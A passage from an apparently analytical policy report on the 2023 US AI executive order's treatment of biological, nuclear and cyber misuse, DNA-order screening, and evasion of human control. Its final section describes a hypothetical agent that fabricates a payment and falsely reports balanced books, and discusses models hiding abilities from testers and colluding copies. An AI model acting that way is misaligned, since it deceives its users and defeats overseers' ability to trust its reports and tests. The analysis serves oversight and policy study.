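- moving a tool for assessing radiological accidents from desktop computers to the cloud
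- infrastructure for building, running and testing AI models for nuclear security

The fund doesn't publish the amount for each part, so the whole $28.4 million can't be counted as spending on AI evaluation. The third part also includes models that NNSA would build for its own uses, such as detecting threats. By the fund's latest figures, NNSA had committed $7,788,750, or about 27 per cent of the total.

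The fund explained that NNSA needed the money because limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden had told the agency to work towards rapid, systematic testing by February 2025. NNSA could evidently red-team one company's models over many months, but by its own account it still could not test models quickly when it applied for the money.

Two later projects are easy to confuse with this work. In mid-2026 NNSA approved its first cloud environment for secret restricted data, which will support the administration's programme for using AI in science, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. It could presumably host model tests, but NNSA did not describe that as its purpose. In April 2026 the department's energy-security office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched a testbed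 called Mjölnir. Utilities, grid operators and others can upload a model and attack it to see how easily it is manipulated or leaks information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The testbed protects the grid from weaknesses in the AI that energy companies use, but does not test whether an attacker could use AI against the grid, which was the natural reading of Energy's task in 2023.

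The Energy Department says NNSA is still the body that assesses AI for nuclear and radiological misuse. Claude is the best-documented subject of NNSA's tests. The department says it also helps test for chemical and biological threats, alongside CAISI, which took over the unclassified work that Biden had assigned to AISI.

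## The biosecurity study and the screening of DNA orders

The order's response to biological weapons covered both the testing of AI models and the companies that make custom DNA and RNA. A customer sends such a company a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and mails it to a laboratory. This process doesn't require AI, but the White House argued that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing these molecules.

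The executive order treats biology as a capability of models in the weapons clause of section 3(k), in the lower compute threshold for biological models, and in section 4.4(a)(ii), which required a study from the National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science. Section 4.4(b) treats biology as a physical supply chain. Restricting a model calls for evidence of uplift, but a company can check a DNA order without knowing whether the sequence came from a chatbot, a design tool or a library.

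### What the National Academies studied

The order required the Defense Department to commission a study of how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and whether the government's own biological datasets, especially those on pathogens, could be dangerous if used to train AI. The National Academies published the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025, about two months after Trump revoked the order.

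The biosecurity study's expert committee concentrated on "AI-enabled biological tools", which are trained on biological data, and on whether these could help someone design an agent that spreads from person to person and causes an epidemic. It left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but included language models trained or fine-tuned on biological data. The committee read the published research and heard from experts between August and October 2024. It used no classified information and did not set out to judge who might attack or how likely an attack was.

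The study therefore mainly covers the specialised models that section 3(k) leaves out. It barely addresses whether a chatbot could help a beginner, which is the danger the weapons clause describes.

The committee's own term for uplift, the extra capability that AI provides, was "∆AI". It looked for uplift at each stage of what biologists call the design, build, test and learn cycle, in which a researcher designs a molecule or organism, makes it, tests it, and uses the results to improve the next design. The committee found the most uplift in design and in generating ideas, and some in analysing results. Building and testing still required laboratory work, which the tools did not necessarily make easier.

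It then assessed three harmful uses, from the simplest to the most complex.

| Use | What the tools could do in early 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Designing toxins and other single molecules | Design new ones and redesign known ones | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Perhaps model a few specific traits | Too little data; many interacting causes |
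| Designing a new virus from scratch | Nothing available could do it | No known dataset to train such a tool |

The committee's flat statement in the last row, that no tool could design a virus, is already out of date. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes. These viruses infect bacteria, and the researchers hope such work will lead to new treatments. The result does much less to weaken the committee's reason for being fairly reassuring about epidemics, which was that scientists lack good data on what makes a virus spread among people or cause severe disease.

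### Watching the data

The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy. The Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute would watch for particular datasets and model abilities, and respond to each in a specific way. For example, if clear links between viral sequences and severity of disease became known, the agencies would test whether models could predict or design that severity. If a model could "predictably" generate a new virus able to replicate, they would assess the risk of weapons development.

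Data comes first in this scheme because a developer needs a large, well-organised dataset before training a capable model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined and shared in a public database. A dataset like that takes years to build, so it gives earlier warning than a test of a finished model. It also reflects what the model learned, which a compute threshold does not. Words like "predictably" are difficult to apply, however. The 16 bacterial viruses may or may not satisfy the condition, and officials would need to set a threshold in advance to avoid arguing about it.

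The committee also wanted much more biological data. It urged federal agencies to pay for public datasets that AI developers can use, to treat their databases as strategic assets, and to keep reliable records of where the data came from. The Homeland Security weapons office had proposed keeping some sensitive sequences out of public databases. The two proposals are compatible, since most biological data has nothing to do with pathogens. But the committee's reassurance rested partly on a shortage of data that its own recommendations were meant to end. The if-then strategy resolves this conflict only if someone checks a proposed dataset before publication, because nobody can recall it later.

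The committee also concluded that screening DNA orders is an important checkpoint, because a dangerous design causes no disease until someone makes it. It wanted more research on screening methods, including ones that use AI.

### The screening framework of 2024

Screening of DNA orders began before the executive order. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, start their history in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private organisations were writing screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* on 13 October 2023, 17 days before Biden signed the executive order.

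The order added pressure to comply and a plan for checking whether screening worked. Under section 4.4(b):

- the White House science office (OSTP) would write a framework for screening
- NIST would work with the industry on technical standards
- agencies that fund life-science research would make their grantees buy from companies that followed the framework
- Homeland Security would devise stress tests of the screening and report on them every year

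OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, and the announcement presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. It applied to "providers", which sell DNA and RNA, and to manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own. Providers had to check each order and each customer. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a forum post from that spring, they also had to report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet basic information security standards.

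The check looks for "sequences of concern". At first, these were sequences that match a pathogen or toxin already under federal control, unless they also occur in an unregulated organism or toxin. Related organisms share many genes, so without this exception providers would flag much ordinary research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains that providers could also exempt listed sequences with no known role in disease or toxicity.

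When an order produces a match, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence, as Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company may still fill the order, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, can have an excellent reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

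The definition was due to change in October 2026 from what a sequence resembles to what it does. The older method compares sequences with known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps a harmful function. Researchers reported a weakness of this kind in *Science* in October 2025, after screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins in computer tests. They did not show that the proteins would have been dangerous. The Hindustan Times notes that the software's makers had sent out fixes before the paper appeared.

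### Research money as the lever

No statute let Biden order private DNA companies to screen orders, but federal agencies can attach conditions to their grants. Universities that depend on grants buy a lot of DNA, so a company that wanted their business would have to follow the framework. Customers who spent only private money could still buy from anyone.

The framework was also weak because a company could qualify simply by stating that it complied, either on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system" and points out that a company that skips screening saves money and may win the order. His company would benefit from a law that bound its competitors, but his account of the incentive is hard to dispute.

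The first parts of the framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Trump had revoked the AI order by then but had left the framework in place. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which required officials to revise or replace the framework.

Despite this, the new order kept the old one's description of the goal. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, quotes the passage in its advice to OSTP. The passage calls for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening and shares 18 consecutive words with section 4.4(b)(i) of Biden's order. That is too many for coincidence, so whoever drafted the passage in 2025 copied it from the 2023 order or from a document that repeated it. But screening now belonged to a policy on risky biological research rather than one on AI.

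The replacement was due in August 2025 and came 15 months late. Until then, companies had a framework that the government had promised to rewrite, as the health department's preparedness office, ASPR, noted on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The stricter definition of a sequence of concern was still due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance companies needed to apply it. ARI, an advocacy group, had warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken the incentive to invest in screening, and it wanted Congress to put the funding condition into law.

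### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes from 2024.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved sellers | Researchers using federal life-science funding | The same, including those who receive the money indirectly |
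| Proof that a seller screens | The seller's own statement | Certification, with software that NIST has verified |
| Outside testing | Planned by Homeland Security | Red-teaming of software and sellers by NIST |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that verified software has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Sellers report them | Sellers and screening services both report |

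An institution that breaches the policy can now lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, even if only one researcher was responsible. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This is a real improvement on self-certification and closer to the "verifiable" screening that both orders asked for. Experts quoted by *Science* broadly agreed. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on that coverage, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening solid progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the benchtop rule covers only new machines, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

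The policy's largest gap is that, like the 2024 framework, it doesn't cover private buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants Congress to cover every seller, and two bills would partly do this. One is Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies give up little by supporting rules for another industry, but that isn't an argument against the rules.

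American law also does not apply abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American buying power to help, since foreign companies that want access to the American market would have to screen orders too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy places duties on sellers and buyers of DNA, but generally not on developers of the AI models that design it. A separate July 2026 policy on high-risk research, also written under Executive Order 14292, similarly excludes purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It does cover plans to create a dangerous agent that someone first designed on a computer.

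### Could a novice do it?

Neither the Academies' study nor the screening rules tested the weapons clause's claim about non-experts. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). This trial measured uplift directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone.

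In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the group without it, so the models provided no uplift by the plain definition of the term.

But nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference, by a standard approximation. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

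After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled results from the individual tasks. They estimated that people with AI succeeded on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate of those without it, which can be true even though slightly fewer people in the AI group finished the whole sequence. The uncertainty range includes the possibility of no effect, and an analysis chosen after seeing the data deserves less trust than a planned one, so the estimate is best treated as a reason to run a larger trial.

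In a follow-up on why the models helped so little, researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The usual explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to put into words. Which explanation is right affects what to expect from better models, because they should make fewer mistakes, but a lack of practical skill may persist however good the advice becomes.

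### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people who have only basic technical training, so it is closer than CB-2 to the order's weapons clause. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and it resembles the National Academies' question about designing new pathogens.

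In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The company had already adopted stronger protections in May 2025, when it said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of the threshold for helping people with basic training. Those protections were a precaution and do not show that novices could succeed.

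Anthropic's phrase "significantly uplift" can be reconciled with the trial. Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models that Hong and colleagues tested, and the statement is about well-resourced actors, who can hire trained staff and buy equipment. These actors can recognise a bad answer and already have the practical skill that a beginner lacks. A model that saves an expert team weeks of planning may be nearly useless to someone who cannot carry out the plan. Helping experts in this way also falls outside the weapons clause's example.

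Work with automated laboratories shows how results can differ when the equipment and staff are already in place. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that people still had to keep running. The companies tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The Hindustan Times reports that the cost of ingredients for a harmless test protein fell about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram.

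The two kinds of evidence also differ in strength. Hong and colleagues compared people with and without AI, while Anthropic judged its own product, largely through tests that outsiders cannot fully repeat. The company has a commercial reason to make its models sound capable and another to make them sound safe, and it's hard to know which is stronger. Reports of misuse are also inconclusive. In September 2026 Anthropic described people who had got around its biological safeguards, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they were "working scientists" and that the company did not claim they meant harm.

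The models of mid-2025 have not been shown to pose the danger that the non-expert clause described. The question is open for the models of 2026, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with them.

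## Cyber misuse in the order's infrastructure and cybersecurity work

The order commissioned a threat assessment for CBRN weapons but none for cyber attack, the second danger listed in section 3(k). No agency had to work out which types of AI model could enable powerful attacks, how much they would add to what hackers could already do, or how the government might oversee them. The nearest equivalent came a year later, when Biden issued a memorandum directing the National Security Agency to find out how much AI misuse could speed up offensive operations. The order itself addressed cyber misuse through several tasks in sections 4.2(c) and 4.3, which were based on different assumptions about the attacker and about what the AI model was doing.

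| Section | Result | Who attacks | What the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(c) | Proposed rule for cloud companies | Foreign hackers who rent American computers | Weapon |
| 4.3(a) | Homeland Security's infrastructure guidelines | Anyone hostile; nobody, where the AI simply fails | Weapon, target or faulty tool |
| 4.3(a) | Treasury's report on financial institutions | Criminals and other hackers, skilled or not; insiders | Weapon, target and defence |
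| 4.3(a) | Energy Department's assessment | Anyone hostile; nobody, where the AI simply fails | Weapon, target, faulty tool or aid to operators |
| 4.3(b) | Defense and Homeland Security pilots | Nobody specified | Defence |

### Guidelines for critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water and banking, which the government divides into 16 sectors. Section 4.3(a) told the agencies responsible for these sectors to assess the risks of using AI in them, including how "deploying AI" might expose a system to failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks. This wording mainly covers AI that operators install themselves and hardly addresses hackers who use their own AI to attack a system.

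The agencies finished their assessments in January 2024, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, then compared them and found three types of risk that cut across the sectors. Homeland Security built its guidelines of 29 April 2024 around these types, which ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, describes as:

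- the use of AI to enhance, plan or scale up physical attacks or cyber compromises
- targeted attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure
- failures in how someone planned, built or ran an AI tool

A water company could face all three risks. A hacker might use an AI model to look for weaknesses in the company's network, someone might tamper with the AI that schedules its pumps, or that AI might make a bad decision in a storm unlike any in its training data. Customers could lose water in each case, but only the first involves misuse of the kind described in section 3(k).

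Even the first type is wider than the cyber clause. It includes automated physical attacks, according to *Security Snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It also covers help with planning attacks, and an attack does not have to be powerful or exploit a software flaw to count.

The grouping makes sense for an operator, who has to keep the service running whatever the cause of a disruption. It is much less useful to an official deciding which models to scrutinize, because a weak model can cause the second and third types of harm as easily as a strong one, and perhaps more easily, since it makes more mistakes.

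The advice was also for operators. SC Media reports that it followed four steps from NIST's AI risk framework, "govern, map, measure, manage". Roughly, a company decides who is responsible for AI, finds out where it uses AI, assesses the risks and acts on them. That works for AI the company has bought, which it can test, limit or switch off. The company can't control an attacker's model in these ways, so it can only improve its ordinary defences against the first type of risk.

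Section 4.3(a)(iv) gave the national security adviser and the budget office 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate steps towards mandating them, in whole or in part. Counting from their publication, that period ended on 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before Trump revoked the order, and no general mandate seems to have followed. A mandate would in any case have bound power companies and hospitals, not the developers of the models that attackers might use.

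A second document, which Homeland Security released in late 2024, also covered developers. It contained recommendations that the AI Safety and Security Board had helped develop. The order had created this board, whose members included technology and infrastructure executives, civil rights leaders, academics and public officials. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) explains that the recommendations set out roles for each layer of the supply chain, from cloud providers and AI developers to infrastructure operators. Like the earlier document, these were only recommendations, so a developer could ignore them.

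### What the banks told the Treasury

Section 4.3(a)(ii) gave the Treasury 150 days to publish best practices for financial institutions. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) released its report on 27 March, a day early. The report is the most informative of the cyber documents about what attackers were doing.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews held in late 2023 with banks, technology firms, data providers and anti-fraud companies. The interviewees worried mainly that AI would lower the barrier to entry for attackers, make attacks more sophisticated and automated, and shorten the time needed to exploit a flaw. Section 3(k) of the order refers to lowering the barrier to entry only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its cyber clause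 doesn't mention beginners. The banks, however, expected AI to help beginners carry out simple, effective attacks and to give moderately skilled hackers abilities that previously only the best-funded groups had.

Interviewees said that the successful attacks they knew of had mainly involved social engineering (tricking people) and faked identities. Neither requires a software flaw, so the AI-assisted crime that banks were seeing in 2023 mostly fell outside the cyber clause.

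The Treasury thought that attackers would probably have the advantage "at least initially", partly because AI could shorten the time they need to exploit a flaw. To use invented figures, if a bank needs 30 days to install a repair once a flaw becomes known, and criminals need 45 days to build a working attack, the bank is safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 10 days, the bank is exposed for 20 days, unless AI also helps it install the repair in 8. In line with this reasoning, the Treasury told institutions to strengthen their risk management, share more information about threats and consider using more AI in their own defences.

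Many banks had already started using AI for cybersecurity. Older security software looks for the "signature" of a known attack, whereas AI tools look for unusual behaviour and can detect new attacks. Attackers can also use AI tools made for defenders to find weaknesses in a bank's systems. The Treasury treated the banks' AI as a target too, since someone could corrupt the data it learns from, and this might be easier for a trusted employee than for an outsider.

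Defensive AI protects large financial firms better than small ones. One large firm estimated that models trained on its own records had halved its fraud. Small banks have too few past fraud cases to train such models, and financial firms share little fraud data with each other. The Treasury expected fraud to move to these smaller institutions as large firms blocked it. This is a weakness in any policy that relies on firms adopting defensive AI, because the weakest institutions may face more attacks than before.

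The interviews are better evidence of what the industry believed than of how much AI helped attackers. The Treasury said that they reflected participants' perceptions, and it ran no tests. Participants disagreed about what "artificial intelligence" meant. Many thought that companies could manage most of the new risks like other computer risks, which is a little hard to reconcile with the prediction that attackers would pull ahead.

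### The energy assessment and what followed it

The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), published on the same day as the infrastructure guidelines, announced a summary report on the benefits and risks of AI for energy. The risks included hostile uses of AI, attacks on AI systems and accidental failures, and Homeland Security divided them in much the same way. The report was separate from the department's work under section 4.1(b), which called for tools to test whether a model's outputs might threaten infrastructure.

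The order's requirement for annual sector assessments ended when it was revoked. The U.S. Department of Energy's later work concentrates on making AI reliable and putting it to use. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) explains that utilities can also use its Mjölnir testbed to compare models and see which withstands attack best, and by what margin. Another programme, described in the department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, develops defensive AI for energy security. The department presents both as carrying out Trump's AI policies, and neither page mentions the 2023 order.

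CISA continued to give similar advice. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, covers AI in the systems that run essential services. It acknowledges that operators will want AI for efficiency and better decisions, then warns of hazards such as a model slowly drifting away from the process it is supposed to represent, which also involves no attacker.

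### The cloud rule

Section 4.2(c) is the cyber provision that most clearly treats a model as a weapon. It concerns companies that rent out computing power, which the government calls "infrastructure as a service". Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can identify the hackers. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to propose rules for checking foreign customers' identities. That work was still unfinished when Biden extended it to AI training through Section 4.2(c).

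Commerce published the combined proposal on 29 January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) compares the identity checks to the "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries. The bureau's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require cloud companies to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, verify the identities of foreign customers, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to run the same checks.

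The AI part would have required a report whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might be useful to hackers. Commerce's definition of such a model is far looser than the cyber clause.

| | Cyber clause in 3(k) | Proposed cloud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Dual-use foundation model | The same, or any model with "technical parameters of concern" |
| What it can do | Find and exploit software flaws automatically | Aid or automate any aspect of malicious cyber activity |
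| Phishing and disinformation | Not covered | Covered |
| Strength | Powerful attacks on many kinds of target | None required |
| Who is involved | Nobody specified | A foreign customer |

Almost any good chatbot can write a phishing email, so this definition alone would have covered a great many models. Commerce planned to narrow it by publishing technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold. Until it did, the order applied a much narrower default, which covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Commerce later estimated that virtually no model then in use had passed 10^26 operations.

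The default would also have missed the malicious cyber actors that the rule's title refers to. A criminal gang does not train a model on that scale. It runs one that somebody else has trained, which would not have triggered a report. Commerce defined training as any process in which a model learns from data, so a gang that rented servers to fine-tune an open-weight model would have been training it. It is unclear whether the cloud company should then have counted the original developer's operations towards the threshold. A foreign government could afford a run of 10^26 operations, but it could also build its own cluster or rent one outside the United States. The customers most likely to appear in the reports were ordinary foreign AI companies.

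A report would have given the customer's details and disclosed that a training run existed. It would not have covered the training data or any test results, so Commerce could have learned who was training a large model but not whether the model was good at hacking. American developers had to report more about their own models under section 4.2(a).

In other respects the rule was stronger. Companies that broke it would have faced civil or criminal penalties, and a company that deliberately avoided learning about a reportable training run would have been treated as knowing about it. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreigners, or for whole countries with many malicious users. Those powers came from the 2021 order and depended on evidence of cyber attacks, regardless of how the customer used AI.

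Many of the objections were older than the AI provisions. When Commerce first consulted on identity checks in 2021, some of the 21 commenters warned that serious hackers know how to evade such checks, and others warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign cloud providers. Commerce estimated that its rule might affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which would have had nothing to report.

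*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, advised Commerce to proceed only with the identity checks for the time being. It pointed out that to monitor dangerous models, officials would first have to determine whether a given model had the relevant "potential capabilities". This was sound advice, because checking identities is a familiar task but there was no agreed way to tell from outside what a half-trained model would be able to do.

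Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place. In March 2026, the White House extended for another year the emergency that provided the legal authority for both. Its notice listed Executive Order 14110 among the steps taken under the emergency, with a note that Trump had revoked the order. A president could therefore order reports on foreign training runs again without new legislation.

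### Using AI to find flaws first

Section 4.3(b) aimed to use AI to improve American cyber defences. It required the Defense Department to run a pilot project on national security systems and Homeland Security to run one on other government systems. Each had 180 days to test AI tools, such as large language models, for "the discovery and remediation of vulnerabilities" in important government software.

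The benefit here comes from discovering vulnerabilities and repairing them. The cyber clause in 3(k) describes the same ability as a danger because the vulnerabilities are exploited instead. A model that finds a flaw in a program has done the difficult first part of both tasks, and whether the flaw is then exploited or repaired depends largely on who is using the model.

This was also the only cyber task with an obvious measure of success. Both departments had to report to the national security adviser within 270 days on the flaws they had found and fixed. Those reports would also have given the White House some evidence about the offensive danger, since a tool that finds many unknown flaws for a defender could find them for an attacker. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced in April that CISA had completed its pilot, but gave no figures. The order did not require anyone to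 publish the reports.

### Why the cyber documents recommend more AI

The CBRN provisions are mostly about keeping dangerous help away from people. The Energy Department could build its tests only to guard against threats, and Homeland Security's weapons office wanted sensitive data kept out of public databases. That office also recommended defensive uses of AI, such as vaccine design, so the contrast with cyber is one of degree. But designing a vaccine differs from designing a pathogen and takes longer. In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in the same programs, and a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone who installs the patch.

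This makes restriction more harmful, because if a government kept capable models away from everyone, some flaws would stay in place until an attacker found them by other means. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* predicts that AI will give infrastructure operators better tools for detecting and responding to attacks, but will also bring new threats. The cyber documents accordingly combine controls on some people, such as foreign cloud customers, with encouragement for others to adopt AI.

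Defensive use of AI also complicates the idea of uplift, because comparing hackers with and without a model would leave out the help that defenders get. A model might double what attackers can do and still leave a well-run bank safer, if the bank's staff gain more from it. The same model might put a small water company in much greater danger, because old industrial equipment can be hard to repair without interrupting the service.

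The strongest argument for some restriction is that defenders need more time than attackers. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and persuade thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't. Giving defenders a new model some months before everyone else would offset part of that disadvantage. None of the order's cyber tasks provided for this head start.

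### The cyber clause and the models of 2026

Paul Scharre's 2023 description of the order's three dangers as "somewhat speculative" no longer fits cyber attack.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a simulated attack with 32 steps. It reported complete success in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and in 6 of 10 in May. Unlike a set of separate exercises, a long simulation shows whether a model can keep going when each step depends on the last. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others (a simplification), raising the success rate per step from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would be enough to double completed attacks from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

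Ten attempts is a small sample, though. If the true success rate had been the same in both months, an improvement this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The finding that a model repeatedly completed the attack is firmer.

A simulated network, or "cyber range", usually leaves out several things that matter in a real attack. Nobody monitors it, so a clumsy move that would set off an alarm has no consequences for the model. Its designers built in a route to the goal, whereas a real network may not have one that the attacker can find. It has no employees who change things during the attack. Success on a single network is also little evidence that a model could attack the "wide range of potential targets" in the clause.

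The lack of defenders could greatly inflate the success rate. If defenders had only a 5 per cent chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each step, the attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32). A success rate of 60 per cent would then fall to about 12 per cent. But real attackers can try many organisations, which a range also leaves out. With a 12 per cent chance against each of ten similar targets, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 70 per cent.

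OpenAI's evidence is more directly relevant to the clause. On 1 September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. In the framework's 2025 version, one way for a model to reach that level is to find and build working exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help. That covers nearly every element of the cyber clause: discovery and exploitation, automation, and a variety of targets. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out this level, so in September it was making a judgement about the model, not just taking a precaution.

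Even allowing for the fact that OpenAI is judging its own product, Astra very probably meets the cyber clause. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. Neither fact would have mattered under section 3(k), which disregards safeguards.

The clause remains a good description of a danger and has held up better than the size and compute thresholds around it. Its weakness is that it gave officials no way to weigh misuse against defensive use, though a model that meets it is also about the best tool available for repairing software. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three months before the Astra decision, defines its own category of model by cyber capabilities alone.

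## Evasion of human control, the category without an agency report

The weapons and cyber clauses of section 3(k) describe what a model could help somebody do, while the clause on evasion of human control describes something a model might do even when its users are honest. Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) to close the month's books. The agent can't make two accounts agree, so it invents a payment and reports that everything balanced. The accountant didn't want a false record, so a check on their identity or motives would have found nothing wrong.

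The definition's closing sentence is poorly suited to evasion of human control. It says a model can meet the definition despite safeguards that try to "prevent users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". Safeguards against evasion have to restrain the model itself, for example by limiting which computers it can reach. On a literal reading, the sentence doesn't cover them, so a developer could argue that a closely monitored model cannot evade oversight and therefore falls outside the clause. The drafters seem to have had misuse in mind.

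### Why list it with weapons and cyber attacks?

The definition sets one threshold for all three dangers, a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model that misleads the people running a power station could meet that threshold as easily as one that helps design a pathogen. The White House also wanted AI systems tested before use, and its definition of red-teaming covers "undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. The developer has the model before release and can run all these tests, so it makes sense to collect the results through one reporting duty.

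The dangers are also connected, because if a model can hide its abilities from testers, their reassuring results on biology and hacking are much less reliable. This is probably the best reason for keeping evasion of control on the list.

One argument against grouping evasion of control with misuse is that evasion depends on what the model learned in training, not on what a user wants. Uplift, the natural measure for the weapons clause, also has no obvious meaning for evasion, because there is no attacker whose success a tester could compare with and without the model.

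Investigators therefore need different evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wants them to establish whether an agent actively tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR also wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

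The remedies also differ, because customer checks and DNA screening don't help when no customer is at fault. The developer can instead change how it trains the model, restrict what the model can access, monitor it and stop it. It may also have to act much earlier, because an agent can cause damage while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas a closed model can't help a terrorist until the terrorist gets access to it. Testing before release may therefore come too late, and the harm may even occur during the test.

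Evasion of control should still be part of a definition meant to pick out models that deserve attention, but it should be studied separately, because expertise in anthrax or malware doesn't explain why a model gives a false account of its work.

### Section 4, task by task

The White House told no agency to carry out such a study.
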